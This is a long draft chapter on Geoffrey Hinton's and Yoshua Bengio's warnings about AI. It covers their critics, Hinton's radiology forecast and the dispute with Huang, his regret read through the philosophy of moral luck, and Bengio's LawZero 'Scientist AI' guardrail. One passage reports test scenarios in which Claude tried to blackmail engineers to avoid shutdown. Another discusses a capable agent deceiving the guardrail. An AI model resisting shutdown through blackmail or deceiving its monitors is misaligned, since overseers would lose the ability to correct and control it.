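Many researchers who had warned for years about harms from AI were dismayed when the founders' fears of extinction received heavy news coverage. They studied harms such as the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023, after facial-recognition software wrongly picked out her photograph. In a talk that year called *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*, Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact at Hugging Face, pointed to its energy use, its use of artists' work without their consent, and its biases.

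Some of these critics had also suffered for their warnings. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell (no relation to the Melanie Mitchell who debated Bengio) had led an AI ethics team at Google. Gebru lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on large language models, and Google dismissed Mitchell about two months later. The paper, published almost two years before ChatGPT was released, warned that such models would repeat the prejudices in their training text, use a great deal of energy, and sound as though they understood what they wrote.

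Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise a walkout of Google employees in 2018 and later became president of the messaging service Signal, criticised Hinton in May 2023 for not supporting colleagues such as Gebru and Mitchell when they took risks. She also thought talk of machines taking over distracted from the companies that already controlled them. Hinton was easy to criticise on this point because he had praised Google's conduct when he left.

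When CNN asked Hinton about the earlier critics, he said their concerns were less existentially serious than the possibility of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Extinction would be worse than a wrongful arrest, but his comparison leaves out how likely each is, and the arrest had already happened. He also did not address Whittaker's complaint, which was about his conduct while he worked at Google.

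Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Their paper, *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, then said how much various risks concerned them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

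The experiments are fairly strong evidence against the idea that worrying more about one risk makes the public worry less about others. They are weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited time and money. A legislature has only so many days for hearings, and a foundation that funds research on superintelligence cannot spend the same money on wrongful arrests. Participants also read the headlines only once, in a survey, which is a weak substitute for months of coverage. The founders may have crowded out other critics in newspapers and parliaments without changing how much ordinary readers cared.

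The charge of neglect fits Hinton better than Bengio, who had worked on the Montreal Declaration and supported rules against discrimination well before 2023. The independent audits Bengio proposed to the Senate could catch biased systems as well as dangerous ones. Whittaker's complaint that Hinton stayed silent is harder to answer, but it concerns his courage and loyalty, not whether machines could escape human control.

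### The radiology forecast

In 2016 Hinton said people should "stop training radiologists now". He expected deep learning to read medical images better than doctors within five years, or perhaps ten. Critics have quoted the remark ever since, because it is the clearest case of Hinton predicting what will happen in the world from what a neural network can do.

Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, with Patrick O'Donnell, 2026). The article also reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging staff than a labour market of its size would normally have. That figure is weaker evidence against Hinton than the headline implies, because it counts the technologists who operate the scanners, while Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

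Hinton was partly right about the technology. According to Wu's *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026), AI systems now help radiologists find abnormalities, measure tumours and decide which scans are urgent, and some draft an interpretation. Wu asks how to train radiologists now that machines do some of this work. She starts from the premise that doctors can safely hand over a task only if they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

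Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for AI in medical imaging at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are real. In a hypothetical example, a tool examines 1,000 scans, 10 of which show a cancer. It finds 9 of the cancers and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy scans. The radiologist has to check all 108 warnings and still look for the cancer the tool missed.

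In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This account is a little generous to himself, because "Stop training radiologists" was advice about people's careers, and if medical schools had followed it, hospitals would have been short of specialists by the early 2020s.

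In *Fool's Expertise* (2026), an essay on The Observation Deck, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill says he thinks Hinton was wrong about radiologists because he never asked what they do all day, and that he is now making the same error on a larger scale. A catastrophe usually has a long chain of causes in different fields, and someone who understands one link may know nothing about the rest. When an aircraft crashes, American investigators send a team of specialists because no single expert could explain it. Cantrill therefore wants people to ask virologists whether AI could help make a new disease, and nuclear experts whether it could get hold of weapons.

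He recommends a study of extinction risk by RAND, an American research institute. Its researchers spoke to 11 RAND experts: six on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk and decision-making, and one on climate change. The researchers left out AI experts to avoid predicting how AI would develop. They asked instead what an AI would have to be able to do to cause extinction in each scenario.

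That is a sensible way to study half of the problem. A virologist can explain what it takes to make a virus, but has no special knowledge of whether an AI will be able to make one in 2030. Cantrill's argument limits the virologist's authority as much as Hinton's, and any forecast of catastrophe needs both kinds of expert. Loss of control depends most on what a trained system learns to do and whether its makers can tell, which is what Hinton and Bengio know most about.

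The radiology forecast is still a fair reason to discount Hinton's timing and his account of how society will respond. He overlooked the rest of a radiologist's job and the obstacles between a good laboratory result and a change in a hospital. Similar obstacles might slow or prevent an AI catastrophe, but they would protect less against systems that can act on the world through software without a hospital having to adopt them first.

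### Jensen Huang's attack and Hinton's answer

In September 2026, Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. "All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang said on Klein's New York Times podcast. He added that the figure was not based on research, and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He called such predictions "hurtful" because they might persuade young people that college was pointless.

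The last complaint would have been fair about the radiology forecast, in which Hinton advised young doctors to avoid a profession that turned out to need them. A list of his better-known forecasts shows that Huang's larger claim is false.

| Hinton's forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| From the 1970s: neural networks would succeed where most researchers expected them to fail | Right |
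| 2015: AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070" | Much too slow for a large share of skilled mental work |
| 2016: people should stop training radiologists | Wrong about the profession, partly right about the technology |
| 2023: a 50 per cent chance of AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years | Still open, with a range that ends in 2043 |
| December 2024: a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within 30 years | Still open, and survival would not refute it |

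Hinton expected too much of AI in radiology and too little of it almost everywhere else, so his record on dates is poor, but he does not always exaggerate. The forecast Huang was attacking, a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, also cannot have failed yet, and it implies that people will probably survive.

Huang had a stronger case when he said that research does not support the number. Hinton agrees, and had told CNN that August that estimates like his own amount to a "wild guess" because there is not enough evidence to calculate one. But a few days before the podcast came out, Huang said there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday, Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. A guess of zero needs more evidence than a guess of 10 per cent, because it leaves no room for error. Huang also has a financial interest in the question, since his company earns most of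 its money from AI.

Hinton answered him in the Guardian on 13 October. He said he was pointing to a serious risk and was not predicting anything specific. If people heard that a bus had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". He added that AI agents had since gone rogue and learned to communicate with one another, which most people had considered fiction only a few years before.

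The bus comparison is useful because it does not depend on an exact figure. Most people would also refuse to board at 1 per cent, so Hinton can admit that his number is a guess and keep his conclusion. The comparison is less helpful as a guide to action, because a passenger who stays off one bus can take the next, while giving up AI would mean giving up the medical and scientific benefits that Hinton expects from it. He has also said since 2023 that nations will not stop developing AI, so in his view people cannot refuse the risk and should work to reduce it.

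Huang and Hinton were closer on policy than their exchange suggested. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that in the same interview Huang supported outside auditors for AI and said that companies unable to control their models should not release them. To follow that rule, a company would need a way to tell whether it could control its models, and Hinton has asked governments and companies to pay for research on this.

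### The charge of hype

A warning that AI could destroy humanity is also a claim that AI is extraordinarily powerful. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product but treats them as reasons for fear instead of hope. On this view, a founder's regret is especially good publicity because it implies that his work was important enough to endanger the world. A public that believes him may trust AI with jobs it does badly.

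Huang makes the charge more bluntly. He says the leaders of AI companies who predict disaster "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and has suggested that some of the alarm is meant to create business for security firms. LeCun is equally impatient with the predictions, but he thinks they are terrible for business. He told Forlini that chief executives who say AI could kill everyone are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because they frighten the public and harm the industry.

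Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is weak evidence for either side. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, points out that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had warned its new investors about the dangers of AI. They bought the shares anyway, so the warnings did not ruin the company. But they may have bought them for its sales and technology, and they might have paid more if Amodei had been more optimistic. Hinton was pleased that Anthropic talks about the dangers, which critics could take as a sign that he trusts companies too much.

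The charge of hype fits chief executives better than it fits Hinton and Bengio, who had no AI product to sell. Bengio asked the Senate for rules that would have restricted his own research. Hinton's usual excuse, that somebody else would have done the work, plays down his own importance. Their warnings can still help the industry without their intending it, and calling someone the "godfather of AI" flatters both him and the technology.

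The charge of hype, however, is that the founders oversell AI, so its strength depends on what AI can do. In 2023 it was reasonable to think they were overrating a chatbot. That is harder to believe now that AI systems prove theorems and write much of the world's new software. These abilities do not show that catastrophe is likely, but critics can no longer dismiss the warnings simply by saying the technology is weaker than it looks.

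### Remorse after success

Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public after they had won Turing Awards and secured their reputations, and after Hinton had shared in a $44 million sale. Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs mid-career over criticism much milder than a prediction of extinction. A sceptic can fairly ask why the public should admire two famous men for regret that came after the rewards.

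This is largely right about what the men risked in 2023. Fortune (2023) described Hinton as giving up a high-profile job at Google specifically to share his concerns, but he had been planning to retire anyway. Bengio kept his professorship. Neither man risked his income the way Gebru and Mitchell had.

They sacrificed more in what they did afterwards. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) describes Hinton's life since Google as a campaign to persuade governments, corporations and citizens. He was still campaigning in September 2026, when, at 78, he addressed a briefing for senators at the US Capitol. Technical work had become harder for him, so public speaking was probably the most useful thing he could do. It also suited him, because he was good at it and it kept him famous.

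Bengio changed his work more than Hinton did. If he had wanted fame above all, he would have had good reason to finish the research that he thought might lead to human-level AI. Instead, he turned his laboratory towards controlling AI, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build advanced AI that is safe and trustworthy. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has since received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. A critic could call that money a reward for alarm, but it commits him to years of work that other researchers can inspect, so they will be able to see if his methods fail.

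These critics also overstate the remorse Hinton expressed in 2023. The New York Times reported that a part of him regretted his life's work, but he told the Spectator that he didn't really have regrets and that the work had been a wise decision at the time. Headlines exaggerated his limited regret, and critics who thought his repentance came too easily were responding partly to that exaggeration.

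<!-- Note to editor: this section does not use S14, which is a copy of the BBC page that the researcher's tool barred. None of the other pages covers Woodruff, Luccioni's talk, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Whittaker, Hinton's reply on CNN, Hoes and Gilardi, Vinsel, the five-to-ten-year limit in Hinton's 2016 forecast, his 2025 remarks to the New York Times, or the December 2024 date of his extinction estimate. Those passages rest on general knowledge and need checking against sources. -->

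## The 2024 Nobel Prize and Hinton's two kinds of regret

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hinton and John Hopfield of Princeton University. In 1982 Hopfield had described a network that stores pictures and, when shown a new one, finds the stored picture most like it. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski built on this network to design the Boltzmann machine. Hinton had now won the best-known prize in science for work that he said might end in disaster. Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, cast him as both Prometheus and Cassandra, and compared him to Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, who worried about his legacy.

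At the press conference that day, a journalist asked Hinton about the New York Times article of May 2023, whose account of his regret he had soon afterwards corrected to "slight regrets". According to Scienceline's *Nobel Prize in Physics goes to two AI innovators* (2024), he distinguished guilt about doing something you knew you shouldn't have done from regret about something you "would do again in the same circumstances" but that may not turn out well in the end. He said he felt the regret but not the guilt.

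Some coverage still made Hinton sound more remorseful than he was. An AFP profile in The Jordan Times, *Geoffrey Hinton, soft-spoken godfather of AI* (2024), said that even in his acceptance speech he was "still talking of regret rather than success". The ceremony was still two months away, and in the remark AFP quoted, Hinton defended his decision, saying he would do the same again but worried that systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control.

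In Stockholm on 7 December, Hinton denied any "guilty regret" and again said he would do the same in the same circumstances, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). But he thought his work might have been unfortunate, because superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected, and he added, "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier." The day before, he had given the Nobel Prize interviewer much the same answer when asked what he could have done differently.

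A year later the Chinese publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao asked Hinton whether he felt responsible for pushing humanity into such a dangerous situation. *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025) reports that he gave two reasons for not feeling guilty. He said he "wasn't very aware of the risks" when he was helping to develop AI, and that without him things "might have been delayed a week or two".

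### The lorry driver

Hinton's regret without guilt resembles agent-regret, a term the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced in an essay called "Moral Luck". Hinton used to visit Williams as a student at Cambridge. Williams's example is a lorry driver who runs over a small child through no fault of his own. Everyone who hears about the accident is sorry, but the driver feels something more because he did it, and he wants to make amends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that other people will try to console him by telling him he could have done nothing else, yet they would think much less of him if he simply told himself so and felt no regret. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes the feeling as distress at bad consequences for which a person is causally but not morally responsible.

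Williams used agent-regret to argue against the idea that a decision is permanently justified or unjustified from the moment someone makes it. He also imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in the South Seas. Williams held that only success could justify this choice, and that nobody could foresee whether the painter would succeed. Hinton takes the opposite view, telling the Spectator that his choice was wise at the time, however it turned out. Most people would probably agree with him that a decision should be judged by what the person knew. The comparison with the painter is also awkward because neural networks succeeded far beyond Hinton's expectations, and he is worried by that success.

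Thomas Nagel replied to Williams in an essay also titled *Moral Luck* (1979). He agrees that the faultless driver will feel terrible, but says the driver has nothing to reproach himself for. If the driver had neglected to have his brakes checked, and this contributed to the child's death, he would blame himself for the death. If no child had run into the road, he would blame himself only slightly for the same neglect. How much he has to answer for therefore depends on luck, which seems unfair, yet people do judge themselves and others this way. Nagel offers no solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) notes that Williams expected the phrase "moral luck" to sound like a contradiction.

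Hinton's distinction leaves out negligence, as in the case of the unchecked brakes. Hinton defines guilty regret as regret over an act that one knew to be wrong, but negligent people don't know, because they fail to think about a danger they should have considered.

| Feeling | What the person did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty regret | Knew the act was wrong and did it anyway | A driver who knew he was drunk |
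| Self-blame for negligence | Overlooked a danger he should have considered | A driver who had not had his brakes checked |
| Agent-regret | Caused harm without being at fault | A careful driver who hit a child |
| Sorrow at the outcome | Did not cause the harm | A passer-by who saw the accident |

Hinton's wish that he had thought about safety earlier sounds like the driver wishing he had thought about his brakes. His remark that he would do the same again doesn't settle whether he was at fault. He explained in 2025 that he meant with the knowledge he had then, and a driver who had given no thought to his brakes would also set off again if he knew no more than before. Nagel observes that blame for negligence seems to depend on the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. Under that rule, a catastrophe adds no blame if the person did nothing wrong, but it can make someone heavily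 to blame for a very small fault.

The rest of Hinton's regret is harder to classify as agent-regret or only sorrow at an outcome. In October 2024 he was talking about something he had done, which suggests agent-regret. In December 2025 he called it "very unfortunate" that AI was coming faster than expected, but people who had no part in developing AI can be sorry about that too. His campaign for AI safety could be an attempt to make amends, but it is weak evidence of agent-regret on its own, because Stuart Russell campaigns about the same danger without having helped to invent deep learning.

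Hinton also differs from the lorry driver because the accident he fears hasn't happened. He can still help to prevent it, and if he succeeds he may have little to regret. His words fit a mild agent-regret, along with much fear about the future and an admission that he should have started worrying sooner. How serious that admission is depends on what he could have foreseen.

### Who had warned

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, argued in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, who should then expect the machines to take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that anyone who uses a machine that works too fast for people to step in had better be sure that the purpose built into it is the one they really want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, predicted an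 "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs a still better one, and so on. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Russell's 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig, which became the standard introduction to AI, has a section on what might happen if the field succeeds.

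Hinton knows at least the first of these warnings. In his Nobel interview he recalled that Turing has about one sentence implying that people are finished once machines become smarter than they are. He said most people don't think about the problem until it gets close. That is probably true, and it explains why he ignored the warning, but it doesn't show that he was right to ignore it.

Still, a researcher who hears a warning that machines may one day take over cannot tell from it whether her own project will lead to that. What she could reasonably have believed depends on when she was working.

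### What a researcher could have believed

In the 1980s she could reasonably have thought the danger had nothing to do with her, because networks were tiny. In the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024), Hinton recalls that most people in AI were very confident that neural networks would never learn to do anything as complicated as understanding natural language. Wright, who interviewed him in 1983, doubts that even Hinton saw everything his approach could lead to. Nobody had a capable system for testing ideas about safety, either.

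Hinton can use only part of this excuse, because he was sure the doubters were wrong. He expected neural networks to work because the brain works. Someone who hopes to reproduce the brain's way of learning has more reason than his critics to ask what will happen when a machine learns better than the brain does.

He did think about misuse in those years. AFP reports that he was unwilling to take money from the US military, then the biggest funder of research like his, and that he moved in 1987 to Toronto, where the Canadian government supported him. That concern is hard to reconcile with his claim in 2025 that he wasn't very aware of the risks. The claim is more plausible if he meant only the risk of losing control of AI.

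By 2012 neural networks clearly worked, although AlexNet could only label pictures. In a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The experts typically gave an even chance of this happening by some time between 2040 and 2050, and about a one in three chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Some of the groups were people already interested in the question, so the survey may have overstated the field's concern. Even so, many informed people did not share Hinton's 2015 guess of "no sooner than 2070", though it was a respectable opinion. A researcher who was 80 per cent confident of such a date would have had good reason to want some colleagues working on how to control such machines, but little reason to stop work on recognising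 pictures.

The excuse was much weaker by 2019. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by researchers from several institutions, including Hinton's team, Google Brain, had listed plenty of practical problems to work on. OpenAI had at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Russell's *Human Compatible* explained the control problem to general readers. A researcher could still reasonably believe that human-level AI was decades away, but had no good grounds for certainty.

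In a telephone interview for the Nobel Prize's website on the day of the award, Hinton praised the biologists who met at Asilomar in California in the 1970s to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. They had acted without waiting for certainty about its dangers. He thought AI researchers would find this much harder, because AI has many more practical uses. That is a fair point about bans, but a poor reason not to study safety, which the field could have done with little sacrifice in 2016 or 2019.

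Hinton could therefore have foreseen the general danger throughout his career, and by about 2016 it was close enough to deserve some of his time. He seems to partly accept this, since he regrets not thinking about safety earlier.

### Somebody else would have done it

Hinton's other defence, that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, doesn't depend on what he knew. Glover (2003), a British philosopher, examines this excuse in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an essay he published in English in 1975. In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer could make the same excuse.

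Glover nevertheless takes the argument seriously. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he judges actions by their consequences, so he accepts that an act which truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thinks people often mistake a small difference for none.

Glover imagines a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive and each steals one person's meal. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Each bowl holds 100 beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so every bandit can tell himself that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, a hundredth of 100 lunches, or one whole lunch.

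Hinton told Zhao that a large number of people developed AI together, and that the press likes to attribute such things to one person. He is right, but each person who contributes to a large harm is still partly responsible for it. If 1,000 researchers each brought AI forward by the "week or two" that he attributes to himself, and their contributions add up, then together they brought it forward by 19 to 38 years.

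Glover also asks what else the scientist could have done. He could have found more useful research to do. He might have influenced his colleagues by refusing on principle, and he would have been free to criticise those who accepted. For most people this influence would be slight, but Glover thinks it could be enormous for someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell, the philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons. Hinton had some of that prominence after 2012, and when he did speak out in 2023, newspapers around the world reported it.

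The excuse also requires an available replacement. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) measures the difference a worker makes by subtracting what her replacement would have achieved. If she saves ten lives a week for a charity, and the next applicant would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. This assumes that people are competing for the job. In the 1980s few people wanted Hinton's, since most of the field thought he was wasting his time. By the late 2010s thousands of researchers could have replaced him in the laboratory, but hardly any could have attracted as much attention by warning about the technology.

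Some people would say that what others might have done is irrelevant, a view Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. The name comes from the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture, in which he said that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that someone who follows the principle strictly may avoid doing wrong himself while others suffer as a result. Even under this principle, Hinton would be at fault only if he believed his research was wrong.

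### What would have happened without him

Without Hinton, researchers would have had backpropagation at almost the same time, since LeCun published a version of it in 1985, a year before Hinton and his colleagues published theirs.

Hinton's later work is harder to replace. CKPG Today reports that in his Nobel lecture he described how students in his, Bengio's and LeCun's laboratories used Boltzmann machines between 2006 and 2011 to give deep networks a first round of training. He said the machines helped convince the field, which had thought deep networks would never work, that they could. Researchers no longer use them this way, but if three leading laboratories relied on his invention for five years, "a week or two" looks much too low.

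Other evidence suggests that the delay would not have been very long. AlexNet relied on ImageNet's pictures and fast graphics chips, which other people had produced. By 2011 a Swiss group that included Jürgen Schmidhuber was winning image-recognition contests with similar networks, so somebody would probably have matched AlexNet within a year or two. A delay of several months to several years seems a reasonable guess for Hinton's whole career, but nobody can calculate it. By contrast, the host of *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* suggests that AI as we know it might not exist without him.

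Hinton plays down his contribution when the subject is credit as well as when it is blame, so he doesn't seem to be doing it just to avoid blame. He called the Nobel a recognition of a large community, and said that Sejnowski could easily have been a third winner. The two had agreed in the 1980s to split the money if only one of them won a Nobel for the Boltzmann machine. Sejnowski refused his half, so Hinton used it to set up a prize for young researchers in Sejnowski's name.

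### Why a short delay could matter

Suppose a dam will burst at noon whatever anyone does. Six hundred people live in the valley below, and from six in the morning buses take away 100 an hour, so the last will leave just in time. Then a workman upstream causes the dam to burst at eleven. He can truthfully say that the flood would have come without him, but 100 people drown because of what he did. If he had brought it forward by only a minute, one or two would have drowned.

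In Hinton's case, the flood is the arrival of superintelligence, and the buses are research into controlling it. He told Zhao that AI was coming so fast that people "may not have enough time" to work out how to coexist with it. If so, someone who made superintelligence arrive sooner has made a difference, even if he changed nothing else.

A later start might not have given people more time to prepare, though. Researchers learn much of what they know about safety from experiments on working systems, as Hinton argued in 2023, so much of the safety work might have started later too. If deep learning had arrived ten years later, researchers would have had much faster computers, and it might have advanced more suddenly. A delay would also have postponed medical benefits, and some patients might have died waiting for them. Hinton may therefore have done more good than harm. This is a better defence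 than saying that someone else would have done the work, which ignores the difference he made.

The replaceability argument would not remove agent-regret anyway. The lorry driver who hit the child would hardly feel better knowing that a second lorry, just behind, would have hit the child a moment later.

### Bengio's self-blame

Bengio also thought that human-level AI was far away, but he doesn't treat this as a full excuse. In his essay of August 2023 he blamed himself for looking away after reading Russell's argument, and in 2026 he reproached himself more openly. He suspects himself of motivated reasoning, or believing something partly because he wanted it to be true. This isn't guilty regret as Hinton defines it, since Bengio did not think at the time that he was doing wrong. But it is worse than carelessness, because he had read the warning and, by his own account, looked away from it.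 Courts in several countries can treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact much as if he had known it, and by that standard Bengio's account of himself comes closer to guilt than Hinton's does.

The difference between the two men seems smaller given what each knew at the time. Bengio thinks he hid from a danger. Hinton told Bostrom in 2015 that he expected political misuse of AI, but he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". By his own definition, Hinton should feel guilty regret only if he believed then that it was wrong to continue, and he says he did not.

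<!-- Note to editor: the researcher's pages do not cover the works of Turing, Wiener, Good and Russell, the Müller and Bostrom survey, the 2016 list of safety problems, GPT-2's release, LeCun's 1985 paper, the Swiss group's 2011 results or the law on deliberate ignorance. Those passages rest on general knowledge and need checking. S18 was labelled "WNYC Studios" but is the Nobel Prize's own page, so the text names it as such. -->

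## From 2025 to mid-2026: both men propose technical solutions

In 2023 Hinton and Bengio warned about superintelligent AI but could not say how to make it safe. By the end of 2025 each had a proposal, and the proposals were nearly opposite. Bengio wanted to build an AI with no goals, which could check what other systems were about to do. Hinton expected a superintelligence to have goals and to get its way, so he wanted developers to make it care about people as a mother cares about her child.

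### Bengio founds LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit based in Montreal, on 3 June 2025. According to LawZero's launch statement (2025), he founded it in response to evidence that the most advanced AI models were developing dangerous behaviour, including deception and self-preservation. When he told the US Senate in 2023 that a system might resist being turned off, he was relying mostly on argument. Anthropic had since found that, in some test scenarios invented by its researchers, its model Claude would try to blackmail engineers to stop them shutting it down. This was the kind of behaviour Bengio had predicted.

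LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly 30 million US dollars. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) names the donors as Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, the grant-makers Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. LawZero announced that a later grant from the Gates Foundation took the total above 35 million dollars. Governments added far larger sums in the autumn of 2026. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reported that Bengio also planned to step down as scientific director of Mila, the institute he had founded.

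### How Scientist AI should work

LawZero's main project is a system called Scientist AI. Companies train most chatbots and agents to achieve a goal, such as finishing a task or satisfying a user. Bengio thinks the danger starts with this training, because a system that learns to pursue goals may also learn to mislead people when that helps. Scientist AI would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Goldman (2026) explains in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that the system would have no goals of its own and would not try to persuade or please anyone.

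In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and his co-authors divide Scientist AI into two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the evidence, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions, giving more weight to the more probable theories. The system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. If an advertisement says that a pill cures baldness, a system that imitates text may repeat the claim, while Scientist AI should consider that the advertiser wants to sell pills.

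LawZero wants to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for AI agents. Be Giant's favourable article *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) describes the procedure. Scientist AI estimates the probability that another system's planned action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above a set threshold.

Suppose an AI agent tidying a hospital's computers proposes to delete some old files, and Scientist AI has two theories about what the files are. The numbers in this example are invented.

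| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files are spare copies | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Doctors still need the files | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | about 5.1% |

With a threshold of 1 per cent, the guardrail would block the deletion. A system that used only the more likely theory would put the risk at 0.1 per cent and let the agent go ahead. In 2023 Bengio had urged his colleagues to give some weight to every view that fits the facts, and he now wanted to build a machine that did the same.

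He also thinks that a system without goals would have no reason to lie about its estimates. Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals, unlike the caged bear in his earlier comparison, which behaves well only because it wants fish.

### Doubts about Scientist AI

Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and that LawZero can finish it in time. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, while other companies' agents are improving quickly. It also has little money for the industry. Hinton told the BBC in January 2026 that large companies were investing about a trillion dollars in data centres and chips, according to a summary on the website Stellar Moments (2026). That is nearly 30,000 times the 35 million dollars LawZero had raised from its early donors.

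The shortage of money matters because a guardrail has to understand the actions it judges. Scientist AI might be impossible to bribe or frighten, since it would want nothing, but a much more capable agent could still deceive it by choosing a harmful action that looked safe.

Small risks also add up. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the guardrail would allow an action with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm. If an agent took 1,000 such actions, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one causing harm would be 63 per cent. The guardrail would therefore have to assess whole plans as well as single steps. LawZero could lower the threshold, but then the guardrail would block more harmless actions, and a company selling agents would be tempted to turn it off.

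People could also misuse an honest predictor, for example by asking it which of several attacks on a power grid was most likely to succeed and then carrying out that attack. Bengio accepts that even a safe method could do damage "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and told Goldman that LawZero had to avoid creating "a tool of domination". In January 2026 he appointed a board to help decide whom to work with and how to share the research. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs it, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari is a member. The board can restrict what LawZero does but would have little power over anyone who copied the method.

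### Bengio becomes more optimistic

On 15 January 2026 Fortune published Goldman's interview with Bengio, who said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier, he recalled, he had felt "desperate" and had "no notion of how we could fix the problem". This matches what he told TIME in August 2023, when he said the situation looked desperate for humanity.

Bengio said the change came from his work at LawZero, which had made him "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. Goldman adds that it came from a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough. So his optimism rested mainly on theory, and LawZero did not expect to have a working product for about another year. He admitted that his view was uncommon among people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

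Bengio was also judging his own project. He told Goldman that people don't allow themselves certain thoughts "if they threaten who we think we are", and applied this to the AI companies and to his own earlier career. It could equally apply to him now, since he has staked the rest of his career on one solution. Still, he had understood the control problem for years without claiming to have solved it, so his new confidence is some evidence that the idea is promising.

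His public statements had changed along with his mood. In an interview at Davos that January, Pomeroy and Whiting (2026) asked him about the "lightbulb moment" that led him to work on an AI with no hidden agenda. But he had not stopped giving warnings. He told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that Fortune reported in October 2025, that major risks from AI could appear within five to ten years and that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction was "not acceptable".

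Bengio had much less hope for the companies than for his method. He told Goldman that many of their leaders shared his concerns but believed they could do good only by staying at the front of the race. A year earlier, he had called the pressure on companies to automate work "irresistible". Even if Scientist AI succeeded in the laboratory, it could make little difference if the companies did not use it.

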